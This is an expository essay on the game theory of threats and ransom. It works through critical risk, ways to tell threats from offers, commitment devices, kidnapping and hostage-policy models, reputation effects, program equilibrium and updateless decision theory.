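# Responding to ransom demands and other threats without encouraging more of them

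## What a threat is and why paying can bring more

Extortion means demanding something under threat of harm. Kidnappers do it when they demand a ransom, criminals when they lock a company's files and sell back the key, and governments when they bomb a neighbour to make it change its policy. The target can usually see that giving in would be less bad than suffering the harm. But giving in shows that the threat worked, so the threatener may come back for more, and others who hear of it may try the same. A target who has sworn never to give in avoids encouraging more threats only if she can keep her word once the harm is close.

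Economists and military strategists began to study threats formally in the 1950s. Among the first were Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg, who both worked for a time at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. Philosophers began to ask what a threat is at the end of the 1960s. Newer work in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, also considers parties that can predict one another closely, as advanced AI systems might.

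### One threat, move by move

Suppose a threatener can do *h* = 500 worth of harm to a target and demands *d* = 100 to leave her alone. Making the threat costs him *c* = 10, which covers finding her, getting into position and risking arrest. Carrying it out would cost him another *k* = 20.

He moves first, and either threatens or stays at home. She then pays or refuses. If she refuses, he carries out the threat or drops it. That makes four possible courses of events (assuming that a threatener who has his money goes away):

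| Course of events | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target pays | +90 | −100 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener carries it out | −30 | −500 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener drops it | −10 | 0 |

A target who is on her own, expects no further dealings with threateners, and is sure that the threat is real will pay 100 to avoid losing 500. The threatener can predict this, so he threatens her and comes away with 90.

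After a refusal, the threatener ends up with −10 if he drops the threat and −30 if he carries it out, since hurting the target gains him nothing. If he cares only about this one encounter, he will drop it. A target who knows this will refuse, and a threatener who expects the refusal will save his 10 by never making the threat. The same four numbers can therefore lead to a profit of 90 or to no threat, depending on what the target believes he would do after a refusal.

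Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, was interested in a distinctive kind of threat, one that the threatener has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after. He does have an incentive to bind himself in advance, because he won't have to carry out a threat that works. The lack of incentive to follow through makes such threats implausible, and *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture given in March 1959, lists four ways to overcome this. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or either seem irrational or be irrational, as in Ellsberg's example of Hitler.

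A threatener with many targets has an easier time. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with twenty victims who might want one of them to resist, since punishing that one keeps the other nineteen paying. With the numbers above, twenty threats cost him 200, one punishment costs 20, and nineteen payments bring in 1,900. He clears 1,680, so the punishment that looked like a waste of 20 is worth its cost.

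### The critical risk

Most targets are not sure whether the threatener will carry out the threat. Let *p* be the chance that he will if the target refuses. Refusing costs her *p* × *h* on average, and paying costs her *d*. Paying is cheaper when *p* is greater than *d*/*h*, which here is 100/500, or 20 percent. If the chance is 30 percent, refusing costs her 150 on average and she should pay, but if it is 10 percent, refusing costs her only 50 on average and she should refuse.

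Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. His lecture began with a newspaper story from December 1958, which Casselman retells in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. A grey-haired woman in a New York bank passed a teller a note saying that the glass on his ledge held acid, that two men were with her, and that she would throw the acid in his face unless he filled her bag with banknotes. He handed over $3,420. Casselman puts the damage to the teller at 0 if he resists and nothing happens, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she punishes him. The critical risk is again one in five, so a teller who thinks it at all likely that the liquid is acid will quickly decide to comply.

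The idea applies beyond blackmail. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defined the critical risk as the probability that leaves a party indifferent between two courses, and applied it to a Soviet government that must either wait or launch a nuclear strike before the Americans do. The critical risk is the loss from taking the precaution, compared with a world in which the feared act never comes, divided by the loss from suffering that act unprepared. For a victim of extortion, this is *d*/*h*. Ellsberg worried that a party with a low critical risk will act on weak evidence. The same applies to ransom, where a small demand backed by a terrible harm succeeds even when the victim thinks the harm only modestly probable.

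The threatener can therefore lower the critical risk by demanding less or threatening more harm. Halving the demand to 50 lowers it to 10 percent. Raising the harm to 5,000 lowers it to 2 percent, though the target may be less likely to believe so large a threat. Schelling thought a threat could be too large only in this sense. For example, the threat of prison would deter overtime parking without anyone having to serve the sentence, unless drivers found it too awful to believe and ignored it.

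Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, later used the same comparison to explain why American threats got the Soviet Union to take its missiles out of Cuba in 1962, but threats and then bombing failed to move North Vietnam, a far weaker opponent, in 1964 and 1965. The Soviet leaders could comply without endangering their regime or their society, and Ellsberg thought American officials were wrong to believe the same of Hanoi. He judged that North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher than the Soviet Union's had been, that its estimate of the actual risk was much lower, and that Washington could do very little about either. Ellsberg had taken part in both episodes, but he made these judgements afterwards, and nobody measured the probabilities. His account still shows why the power of the threatener's weapons is a poor guide to whether the target will yield.

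*d*/*h* has two gaps as a guide for targets. The first is that it assumes payment guarantees safety. If there is a 10 percent chance that the harm comes even after she pays, she needs to be 30 percent sure the threat would be carried out if she refused before paying makes sense, because payment removes only part of the danger.

It also counts the payment as the whole cost of paying. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of how threats work and how to prevent them, points out that meeting a demand for $10,000 may cost well above $10,000 if others learn from it that threats against this target succeed. Suppose each payment has a 50 percent chance of bringing another demand for 100, which the target will also meet. She should expect to pay 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, 200 in all, and the critical risk doubles to 40 percent. If the chance of a further demand is 80 percent, the expected total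 is 500, equal to the harm itself. Even a target who is certain that the threat would be carried out then gains nothing by paying, provided that refusing would have ended the demands.

### Offers, warnings and promises

Not every "do this or else" is a threat, and a target who refused all of them would fare badly. An offer makes available something the other party would not otherwise have had. In 1975 the philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed telling the two apart by comparing three situations: the target complies, the target refuses, and nobody made the proposal. As *Coercive Offers* describes his test, a proposal is an offer if complying is better than the other two situations, which are equally good. It is a threat if having no proposal is best and refusing is worst. The target above faces a threat, because she would be at 0 without the proposal, at −100 if she pays and at −500 if the threatener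 punishes her refusal.

Steiner called a proposal a "throffer" if complying would leave the recipient better off than if no proposal had been made, and refusing would leave them worse off. The ultimatum that ended the Cuban missile crisis was roughly a throffer. Ellsberg recounts that Washington backed its demand with the prospect of force while privately telling Khrushchev that American missiles would soon leave Turkey. *Coercive Offers* rejects Steiner's conditions as they stand, because an offer of something you would rather not take is still an offer.

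A warning is a report about consequences that the speaker did not arrange in order to influence you. The philosopher Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, gives the example of a man on a rope bridge who shouts to a friend that it will break if she steps onto it. This changes her beliefs and behaviour, as a threat would, but he is only telling her about the situation she was already in, whereas a threatener tries to change it. Schelling drew a similar distinction between statements about one's own future acts. A shopkeeper who says he will cut his prices if his competitor does may be describing what would then be in his interest, but a driver who says he will ram any car that does not give way would have no reason to do it.

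A ransom demand includes a promise as well as a threat. The threatener must persuade the target that he will do harm if she refuses and that he will refrain if she pays, but once he has the money, nothing may hold him to his word. Schelling illustrated this difficulty with a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to identify him. They may search desperately for a way to make the oath binding and not find one. Liability to lawsuits gives companies a way to bind themselves, because a customer who can sue has reason to trust their promises beforehand.

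### Two tests

According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work on coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" has distinguished threats from other proposals by their effect on the target. These accounts compare the target's prospects under the proposal with a baseline, the situation before it was made. For Nozick, a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of an act worse than they would have been in the normal course of events. This may be called the baseline test.

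The word "normal" causes two problems. The university handout *Coercion* (2026) reports an objection by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they normally were, yet has only made them a poorer offer. "Normal" can also mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Suppose a slave-owner proposes to skip the daily beating if the slave does an extra task. This is an improvement on an ordinary day, so it is a threat only if the baseline is a life without beatings, to which the slave has a right. In another of Nozick's cases, a drug supplier tells an addict that he must now perform a disagreeable task as well as pay the usual $20. This looks like a threat only when compared with an ordinary day, since nobody has a right to a regular supply of drugs. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* objects that Nozick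 switches between the two baselines from case to case, and the objection seems fair. Each choice gives the answer most people want in that case, but this does not provide a rule for choosing the baseline.

One can instead apply a cost test to the threatener, under which a conditional plan to harm someone is a threat only if carrying it out would leave the planner worse off than if he had never made the plan. In the example, he would be at −30 instead of 0. If he would gain from the harm, he will do it whether or not the target has a reputation for giving in, so her refusal will not discourage him. If it would leave him worse off, he has a reason to make the plan only because she might give in.

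Together, the two tests give a working definition. A threat is a conditional plan to harm the target that the threatener makes to change the target's behaviour and would not otherwise want to carry out.

### Where the tests agree and where they do not

**A rolling boulder.** A boulder is rolling towards a house, and moving out would cost the owner 100. Nobody has proposed anything to her and nobody else loses anything if it hits, so by either test there is no threat. She should move if the chance of a hit is above her critical risk, since staying will not make future boulders less likely. If a man loosened the boulder and now wants 100 to stop it, she is back in the original example. In a harder version, he sets up a machine that releases the boulder unless she pays, and then leaves the country. Her reputation can no longer affect what the machine does, but he built it because he expected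 people like her to pay, which is reason enough to still call it a threat.

**Rent and eviction.** A landlord tells a tenant to pay the rent or leave. Eviction is a harm compared with her present life in the flat, but not compared with the lease, which gives her the flat only as long as she pays, so the result of the baseline test depends on the baseline chosen. The cost test is more useful. If a tenant never pays, the landlord does better to let the flat to somebody else, even if he knows that the prospect of eviction has never changed any tenant's behaviour. His demand is therefore a warning, and a tenant who "refuses to give in" to it will lose her home without deterring anyone. But forcible eviction is troublesome, and Schelling remarked that shutting off the utilities is an easier way to get tenants out. If no new tenant is in sight and eviction costs more than an empty flat is worth,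 the landlord may be making a threat after all.

**A lawsuit with some merit.** A claimant demands 100 and says she will otherwise sue for that amount, which would cost her 20. If her chance of winning is 60 percent, the suit is worth 40 to her, and she will sue even if the defendant refuses to pay. If her chance is 10 percent, she expects to lose 10 by suing, so the demand makes sense only as a way to frighten the defendant into settling. Her letter may be identical in both cases, and the defendant often cannot tell whether her chance is above 20 percent, the point at which she breaks even. Reputation makes this harder to judge. Schelling noted that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen because it has later accidents to consider.

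Schelling counted the threat of a costly strike over a few cents an hour among those that the threatener would have no incentive to carry out. He was right by the cost test, because the members would lose more in wages than the few cents would bring back. A worker who says she will leave for a better-paying rival is giving a warning, because leaving is in her interest. Many strikes fall between these two cases, and baselines don't help classify them because the two sides start from different ones. The employer considers it normal that people come to work, while the union considers it normal that nobody has to work at a wage she rejects. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, an essay for readers interested in decision theory, mentions firefighters' strikes, in which city hall and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public.

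**Punishment by the state.** Prisons are expensive, so a government that jails a tax evader is worse off in that case than if it had never made the law, unless he would otherwise have gone on to do more damage. By the cost test, then, much of the criminal law consists of threats, and a citizen who resolved never to yield to threats would have to resolve never to yield to the law. *Factors of extortion scenarios* accepts something close to this conclusion. It concedes that a law punishing people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion of anyone who would by default have walked past. It argues that people accept such laws because the average person is better off where they exist, and that the same holds for retaliation against those who did harm first. That is a good reason to want criminal law, but it is separate from both tests, so the rule "never give in to threats"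 still needs an exception.

### Why a rule of refusal needs the line

A rule of refusing threats is useful only to someone who can tell threats from trade, because the payoffs can look the same. For example, a baker spends 10 on baking a loaf and asks 100 for it. If he does not sell it, getting rid of it costs him 20. A very hungry customer values the loaf at 500. If getting the loaf for nothing counts as 0 for her, she is at −100 if she buys it and −500 if she goes without, while the baker is at +90 or −30. If he relents and gives it to her, he is at −10 and she is at 0. These figures match the last three rows of the table above. The cost test alone would wrongly class the baker's offer as a threat, since an unsold loaf leaves him worse off than if he had never baked. The two cases differ only in the first row, where the target would be at 0 without the threatener, but the customer would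 be at −500 without the baker.

This account of threats therefore depends on an undisturbed state that never occurred. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* questions why that state should matter. By the time the target has to decide, the demand has been made and the undisturbed state is no longer available, so why should it count for more than any other state that will not occur? Yet without some privileged default, the essay points out, a stranger who refrains from blowing up your car has given you a charitable gift. The essay suggests that "blackmail" may not be a simple property of the decision problem, but a name for the feeling that one ought not to cooperate, an intuitive answer to a difficult problem that we reach without seeing the reasoning behind it. If so, the rule "don't respond to blackmail" relies mostly on an intuition that nobody has spelled out.

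Several replies try to define the default more clearly. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also finds that extortion and bargaining over a trade have equivalent payoffs, and it calls the usual notion of a default vague. It suggests using what the other party would have done if he were just maximising his own utility. A commenter on the blackmail essay offers a more precise definition, which is what the other party would have done had he believed that you do not respond to incentives. Suppose a man standing by a pond wants $1,000 to pull out a drowning child. He is threatening you if he is a decent man who would have gone in anyway, but making you an offer if he is completely callous and would have walked on.

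This has the awkward result that someone could profit from making himself enjoy cruelty, because all his threats would then become offers. A person who likes blowing up cars and wants $10,000 to leave yours alone would not be threatening you. Few car owners would agree. Part of the answer is the same as for the boulder machine. If he acquired the taste because targets pay people who have it, the target should judge him by what he wanted before he acquired it. If he always had it, his case is more like the boulder's, and refusing to pay him may not protect anyone.

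The most useful reply in the thread is to consider what the target would like other people to do. She wants traders to pick her and threateners to pick somebody else. Buying bread at a fair price will bring more bakers, which she will welcome, while paying men who loosen boulders will send more men up the hill. The sceptic is right that this does not separate trades from threats by payoffs alone, because it requires a guess about how others would have acted had she been known to behave differently. But evidence can bear on that guess, since it concerns the behaviour of actual people. The reply also explains why the distinction is worth making, since the objection to paying a threatener was always that it brings more threats.

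### Paying and giving in

If that is the objection, it applies only to payments that reward the threatener. Giving in, in the strict sense, means meeting a demand in a way that makes the threat profitable, so a target can pay without giving in. The threatener in the example has spent 10 before the target responds. If he settles for 5, he loses 5 overall. He also loses if he gets the full 100 and the police then take it back, or, on average, if the target pays so rarely that the average threat brings in less than he spends on it. In each case the target pays or may pay, and she has some hope of avoiding the loss of 500, but a threatener who knew in advance how she would respond would have had no reason to make the threat.

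Working out whether he does know, and whether he would accept such terms or punish her for them, is harder than the arithmetic. The bank teller of 1958 certainly paid. The woman dropped the bag on the pavement just outside and ran away when somebody picked it up and tried to hand it to her. She seems to have left the $3,420 behind, in which case her threat earned her nothing. But that was luck, and the next person with a glass of colourless liquid would have learned only that the teller had filled the bag.

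## How a refusal to pay is made credible

A threatener who knew that his target would refuse to pay would not threaten her, so a target has good reason to announce that she never pays. She loses nothing by announcing it. But once he makes a threat she believes, she loses 500 by refusing and 100 by paying. He can also work out that she would save 400 by paying, so he has no reason to trust her announcement.

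Calling an announced refusal a policy does not make it more credible. Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, imagines Patrick, whose blackmailer predicts his behaviour very well. Patrick would like to adopt a policy of refusal, because a blackmailer who foresaw a refusal would not risk making the threat. But Patrick can drop the policy when the demand arrives, he will then be better off doing so, and a good predictor will foresee this. Some decision theorists think a rational agent would keep to the policy anyway, as the next section discusses. Otherwise, someone in Patrick's position needs a device that removes the later choice or changes its consequences.

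### Schelling's devices

The most direct way to make a refusal credible is to have nothing to pay with. Schelling remarked that a person could escape extortion by getting his assets legally impounded, or by breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques. Banks use time locks on their vaults to similar effect. In the running example, this removes the row in which the target pays, so the threatener can expect −10 or −30 if he makes a threat and 0 if he does not. The drawback is that the target cannot use the money for anything else either, and if someone who has not heard about the lock threatens her anyway, she can no longer pay to avoid losing 500.

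She can instead keep the money and attach a penalty to handing it over. If paying the ransom also triggers a fine of *F*, her critical risk rises from *d*/*h* to (*d* + *F*)/*h*. A fine of 100 raises it from 20 to 40 percent, and with any fine above 400 she will refuse even a threat that is certain to be carried out. England once had a law of this kind, which Schelling mentions: anyone who bought off the pirates along its coast committed a grave offence. This looks cruel to the victims until one considers what it did to the pirates' prospects. (A later section covers modern payment bans and their results.)

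Private penalties are easier to undo. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. The seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. Likewise, a target who has promised to give a friend 400 if she ever pays a kidnapper will ask the friend to release her from the promise, and a decent friend will agree. Schelling's remedy is to bet with so many people that nobody could reach them all in time. Pruss instead assumes an agent who can lower his own utility for chosen outcomes but can never raise it again. Such an agent might build a robot that gives him a painful shock if he gives in, which works only because Pruss assumes that nobody can switch the robot off.

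Delegation gives the decision to someone with different instructions or interests. Suppose a clerk controls the target's money, will lose his job if he pays a ransom, and loses nothing if the harm of 500 falls on his employer. The decision now depends on his payoffs instead of hers, so he refuses. Yale, Schelling's university, protected its instructors by denying them the power to change a recorded course grade. A narrow agenda can protect negotiators in a similar way. If a government authorizes them to settle the duties on cheese and cars and to discuss nothing else, the other side gains nothing by threatening to raise a third tariff.

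The threatener may respond by threatening the clerk. Schelling noted that rotating watchmen and policemen, or pairing them at random, protects them from threats as well as bribes. The threatener may also not believe that the clerk is unable to comply. Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes on credible commitment, *National Security Strategy*, give the example of a totalitarian leader who refuses to believe that Congress can constrain an American president. If the constraint is real, his disbelief can cause the breakdown that the constraint was supposed to prevent.

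A target can also make herself impossible to reach. A kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if he cannot talk to the family, so Schelling suggested a law, which he admitted was perhaps impractical, to confine all interested friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurs. In the example, the target cannot meet a demand she never hears, so the threatener wastes his 10. But if he has already bound himself to do the harm before he finds out that she is unreachable, she loses 500 without having had a choice. The secret ballot is a milder variant, in which voters can hear the threat but cannot prove how they voted, so punishment cannot depend on whether they complied. It does not help against ransom demands, since a kidnapper knows whether he has the money.

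Insurance reduces the harm that the target herself would bear. If other people have agreed to bear 450 of the 500, refusing costs her 50 and paying costs her 100, so she needs no resolve to refuse. Schelling includes this kind of risk-sharing among the defences of a threatened party, and for damage to property it may be the best of them. It does little for the parents of a kidnapped child, and a policy that reimburses the ransom instead of the harm undermines refusal by making it cheaper to pay.

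Finally, the target can stake her reputation on refusing. Schelling quotes the universal excuse of people who do not want to make a concession: "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else." The excuse is convincing only if everyone else would find out about the concession. Both the pledge not to pay and the outcome therefore have to be public, because she doesn't risk her reputation if she can pay secretly.

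All these devices must be in place, and the threatener must know about them, before he spends his 10. Slantchev illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets have built a machine that automatically responds to any nuclear explosion on their territory by contaminating the whole atmosphere. It would be a perfect deterrent, but the Soviets have not told the Americans about it.

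### Kidnappers and the families who pay them

Without a way to make its refusal credible, a target is surprisingly easy to exploit. *A simple game model of kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) considers a kidnapper who would gain nothing by killing his hostage and would be punished more heavily for it. As *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates it, the kidnapper demands an amount *D* and the family offers an amount *C*. A calculating kidnapper will always take *C* and release the hostage, but Selten allows for some chance that he will kill irrationally because the offer disappoints him. That chance is *a*(1 − *C*/*D*), where *a* is between 0 and 1, so it is zero if the family offers the full amount and *a* if it offers nothing.

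This is enough to make kidnapping work. If the family values the hostage's life at *W* and the police catch the kidnapper with probability *q*, his best demand is

*D* = *a*/(1 + *a*) × *W*/(1 − *q*),

and the family pays all of it. For *W* = 500, *a* = 1/2 and no chance of capture, he demands 167. Even if *a* is close to 1, he will not ask for more than half of *W*, because above that the family does better to offer part of the money and run some risk.

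In this model, better policing can raise ransoms while making kidnapping less attractive. If *q* rises to 20 percent, the demand rises from 167 to 208, because the family now has some chance of getting its money back. But the kidnapper keeps the money only 80 percent of the time, so his expected takings are still 167, from which he has to subtract the risk of punishment. If he considers the punishment worse than losing 833, he will not kidnap anyone.

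The family in Selten's model decides whether to pay only after it hears the demand. If it had locked its money away beforehand, *C* would be zero even if the family wanted to pay, and the kidnapper would risk capture with no prospect of a ransom.

### When a no-concessions pledge deters

Governments usually declare that they will never negotiate with hostage-takers, rather than locking their money away. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to bind itself with such a declaration. In their model, which Sandler and Arce (2003) summarised in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first chooses how much to spend on security. More spending makes an attempt to seize hostages more likely to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to try, based on their chances of seizing someone and of getting what they want afterwards. There may be no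 attack, a failed attack, a successful one that wins concessions, or a successful one that wins nothing.

According to Sandler and Arce, the pledge deters if four conditions hold:

- The terrorists believe it.
- The government knows in advance what refusing will cost.
- The terrorists gain only from concessions.
- Security spending is high enough to prevent successful hostage-taking.

The running example shows how much depends on each condition. If every attempt succeeds and every refusal ends in harm, a hostage-taker breaks even when the government pays one time in four, since a quarter of his gain of 90 equals three quarters of his loss of 30. If security stops half of all attempts, he needs a payment in one of every three cases where he gets through. If only one attempt in ten gets through, he just breaks even against a government that always pays, because a tenth of 100 equals his cost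 of 10. Good security can therefore substitute for a credible pledge. Taken literally, the fourth condition even makes the pledge unnecessary, because nobody would ever be able to demand anything.

The third condition fails if the terrorists want publicity or martyrdom. If the attention they get from a refused hostage-taking is worth 40 to them, they end up at +10 instead of −30 and will attack even if they believe the pledge completely.

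The second condition fails when one hostage is valuable enough. Suppose a government rates the harm of losing an ordinary hostage at 500 and the harm of a concession at 700, made up of 100 now and 600 from later kidnappings. It will refuse to concede, and its pledge to refuse is sincere. Then the terrorists capture somebody whose death it rates at 2,000. The harm of conceding is still about 700, so it concedes. Economists call such a no-concessions policy time-inconsistent, because refusing was the best plan beforehand but is no longer the best choice once that hostage is taken.

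A pledge not to pay that holds for ordinary hostages but breaks for exceptionally valuable ones gives kidnappers a reason to target the valuable ones, because kidnappers choose whom they take. The exceptions would matter less if victims were picked at random. If one hostage in twenty were valuable enough to be ransomed, the chance of payment would be 5 percent and kidnapping would lose money on average.

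Sandler and Arce mention two governments that departed from their declared policy. The Reagan administration traded arms for the release of Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized in Maalot in May 1974. These cases show that governments can break firm pledges, but not how many kidnappings the pledges had prevented. The proposed remedies are a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for conceding. With the figures above, the decision-makers would have to lose more than 1,300 from the punishment, and no fixed amount is sure to be enough, because nobody knows in advance who the next hostage will be. In their later handbook chapter *Terrorism*, Sandler and Arce (2007) counted at least five unstated assumptions behind the never-concede policy and concluded that they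 seldom hold in practice.

### The chain-store paradox

Lapan and Sandler also considered a government that faces repeated incidents and has a reputation to lose. It seems clear that this should make a refusal more credible. In the running example, refusing costs the target 400 more than paying, and every later threat it deters saves her 100. A refusal that deters five threats is therefore worthwhile, and a target who expects twenty threateners should be willing to refuse the first to deter others.

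Selten found a flaw in this reasoning. He described a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of a series of towns, and can either accept the competitor or start a ruinous price war. The same argument applies to a target who faces twenty threateners in turn, each of whom knows everything that has happened before. She pays the twentieth because there are no later threateners to deter. Refusing the nineteenth would not deter the twentieth, who will be paid regardless, so she pays the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier threatener. Each can work out that he will be paid, so even the first makes his threat and gets the money.

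Selten called this a paradox because the logic is sound, yet hardly anyone would expect an actual chain store to behave that way. The argument holds only if the series has a known last round and everyone is certain that the target would rather pay than suffer the harm.

### A small chance that she never pays

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, removed this certainty by supposing that the later player has a small chance of being "strong", meaning that she prefers to fight even in a single encounter. In ransom terms, a few targets would refuse out of pride or principle even if nobody heard about it. An ordinary target, who would rather pay, can then gain by behaving like one of them. In the same journal issue, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) used a similar idea in *Predation and Reputation*, with more institutional detail in their models. They were answering the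 argument that predatory pricing costs too much and seldom drives a rival out.

The effect is strong because threateners learn from refusals. In the running example, a threatener will come only if he thinks the chance of a refusal is at most 75 percent. Let *p* be the probability he assigns to the target being someone who never pays. Such a target always refuses, so by Bayes' rule the next threatener who hears of a refusal will divide *p* by the chance of a refusal, giving at least *p*/0.75. Each refusal therefore raises *p* by at least a third. If *p* starts at 10 percent, eight refusals bring it close to 100 percent, and nobody will threaten the target again. In a long enough series of threats, even an ordinary target would find it worth refusing that often, and if the early threateners understand this, they will not come in the first place.

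Kreps and Wilson's numerical example shows what happens near the end of a series of threats. They assume a 10 percent chance that the player is strong, and opponents who gain as much from a concession as they lose from a fight. To match this, let *k* be 80, so that a threatener gains 90 if she pays and loses 90 if she refuses and he carries out the threat, as all of them do here. Their model also requires the benefit of deterring one threat to exceed the extra cost of one refusal, so let *h* be 150. Refusing then costs her 50 more than paying, and deterring a threat saves her 100. Twenty threateners come in turn. The table follows the case in which she has not yet paid anyone.

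| Threateners left, including this one | Chance that she never pays, as he sees it | What he does | Chance of refusal if he threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | Stays at home | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | Stays at home | 80% |
| 3 | 10% | Threatens | 40% |
| 2, after one refusal | 25% | Threatens half the time | 50% |
| 1, after two refusals | 50% | Threatens half the time | 50% |

The first seventeen threateners make no threat. An ordinary target would certainly refuse any of the first sixteen, because paying would reveal that she is ordinary and bring a threat in every remaining round.

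The eighteenth threatener makes his threat, and from here on an ordinary target has to choose at random whether to pay. She refuses him one time in three. Including the 10 percent of targets who always refuse, the overall chance of a refusal is 40 percent, so he expects a small profit. If she refuses, the nineteenth threatener raises his estimate of the chance that she never pays from 10 to 25 percent (0.1 divided by 0.4).

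A fixed rule would not work for an ordinary target. If ordinary targets always refused at this point, the next threatener would learn nothing from a refusal. He would still put the chance that the target never pays at 10 percent and come anyway, so refusing would gain the target nothing. If ordinary targets always paid, a refusal would prove that the target never pays, and any ordinary target could then scare off the last two threateners for an extra cost of 50.

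An ordinary target expects to lose 300 whether she pays the eighteenth threatener or refuses, so she is willing to leave the choice to chance. If she pays, the last two will threaten her as well, and she loses 300 in total. If she refuses, she loses 150 at once. Half the time the nineteenth then makes no threat and she pays only the twentieth, which costs her 100. The other half of the time he does threaten her, and she can expect to lose another 200 whether or not she pays him. These later losses average 150, which brings the total to 300. Over the whole series she also expects to lose 300, compared with 2,000 if everybody had known from the start that she would pay.

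Even a slight suspicion that the target would rather refuse than pay can deter threateners. In this example, the probability needed halves with each additional round, so a chance of one in a thousand is enough to keep threateners away as long as more than ten of them remain. Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that deterrence can work even if every threatener knows she would rather pay, as long as they are unsure whether the others know it. Each is then deterred by the possibility that she might refuse in order to impress the others.

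A single payment ends such a reputation, however, because only an ordinary target ever pays. In the equilibrium Kreps and Wilson describe, later threateners ignore any refusals that follow a payment. The target must also care enough about later rounds. With the original figures of 100 and 500, Kreps and Wilson's formula implies that an ordinary target will pay the first threatener if each round matters less than 80 percent as much to her as the one before. A family that is unlikely to suffer a second kidnapping is in roughly this position. Slantchev adds that a reputation must carry over from one situation to the next, and considers all these requirements difficult to meet. If the threateners have reputations of their own, both sides may hold out despite heavy losses, each hoping that the other will give in first.

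### Commitments that can be inspected

A computer program can provide more direct evidence than a reputation about what somebody will do, because the other side can read it. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies games in which the players hand in programs instead of choosing their moves. Each program receives the text of the other as input and then picks a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by handing in a different one.

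The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Suppose both players submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". They will cooperate, and neither can gain by changing a line, because the change would make the other program defect. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure against an opponent trying to minimize their payoff.

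A target can make its refusal credible with a very short program that refuses every demand. A threatener who reads the program and knows that it controls the money will not make a threat. The objection to a bare promise does not apply here, because nobody makes a decision when the demand arrives. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without reconsidering it. A program is already such an automaton, and anyone who reads its text can verify the plan.

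Reading code makes threats credible as well as refusals. The threatener could submit a program that always threatens and always carries out the threat after a refusal. The target can then do no better than submit a program that pays, losing 100, so this pair of programs is also a program equilibrium. Who prevails may depend on who could commit first, a problem discussed in a later section.

Comparing programs by their text is brittle, because two programs that behave identically will count as different if one contains an extra comment. Comparing their behaviour is also difficult, because two programs that each simulate the other before deciding may never finish, and no general method can tell from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever make a payment. A target who wants others to trust her program should therefore keep it simple enough for them to check. A trained neural network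 is a poor candidate, because people can copy and compare its weights exactly and still not know how it will respond to a demand that nobody has tried on it.

Even when everyone understands a program, inspecting it reveals only what that program would do. The threatener also has to know that the program will actually run, that nobody will replace it after the inspection, and that its owner has no other account to pay from. A company might publish a payment system that rejects every ransom demand, but if its directors can still authorise a bank transfer by telephone, the threatener will make the demand to them instead.

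## Updateless refusal, a policy chosen as if before the threat

Some decision theorists think that Patrick, the blackmail victim in the previous section, can refuse without a binding device. In their view, he should choose his response as if no demand had come yet, and then carry it out. They call this kind of choice updateless because receiving the demand does not change his view of which policy is best.

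### Counterfactual mugging

The reasoning is easier to follow in a case without a threat. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagined Omega, an honest being that can predict what anyone would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $1,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. (Nesov's prize was $10,000, and his heads and tails were reversed.) The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money. You will get nothing in return for paying.

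Before the toss, being a payer is worth 450 on average (half of 1,000 minus half of 100), and being a refuser is worth nothing. After heads, paying costs 100. Someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT), the view that you should choose the act whose effects are best from now on, therefore keeps the money. So does someone who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that you should choose the act you would be gladdest to learn you had chosen. The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* calls both theories dynamically inconsistent here, because their followers would see the value of agreeing beforehand to pay but refuse when Omega asks.

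Wei Dai (2009) proposed a solution in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that an AI that can read its own source code should treat its choice as settling what that code outputs for a given input, and consider everything in the world that depends on that output. He wrote Nesov's case as a short program in which the agent's code affects the result on both sides of the coin. On heads, the agent hands over $100 or keeps it, and on tails, Omega predicts what the agent would have done on heads. The agent's single output for the input "heads" affects both branches, so knowing that the coin landed heads does not remove the tails branch from the calculation.

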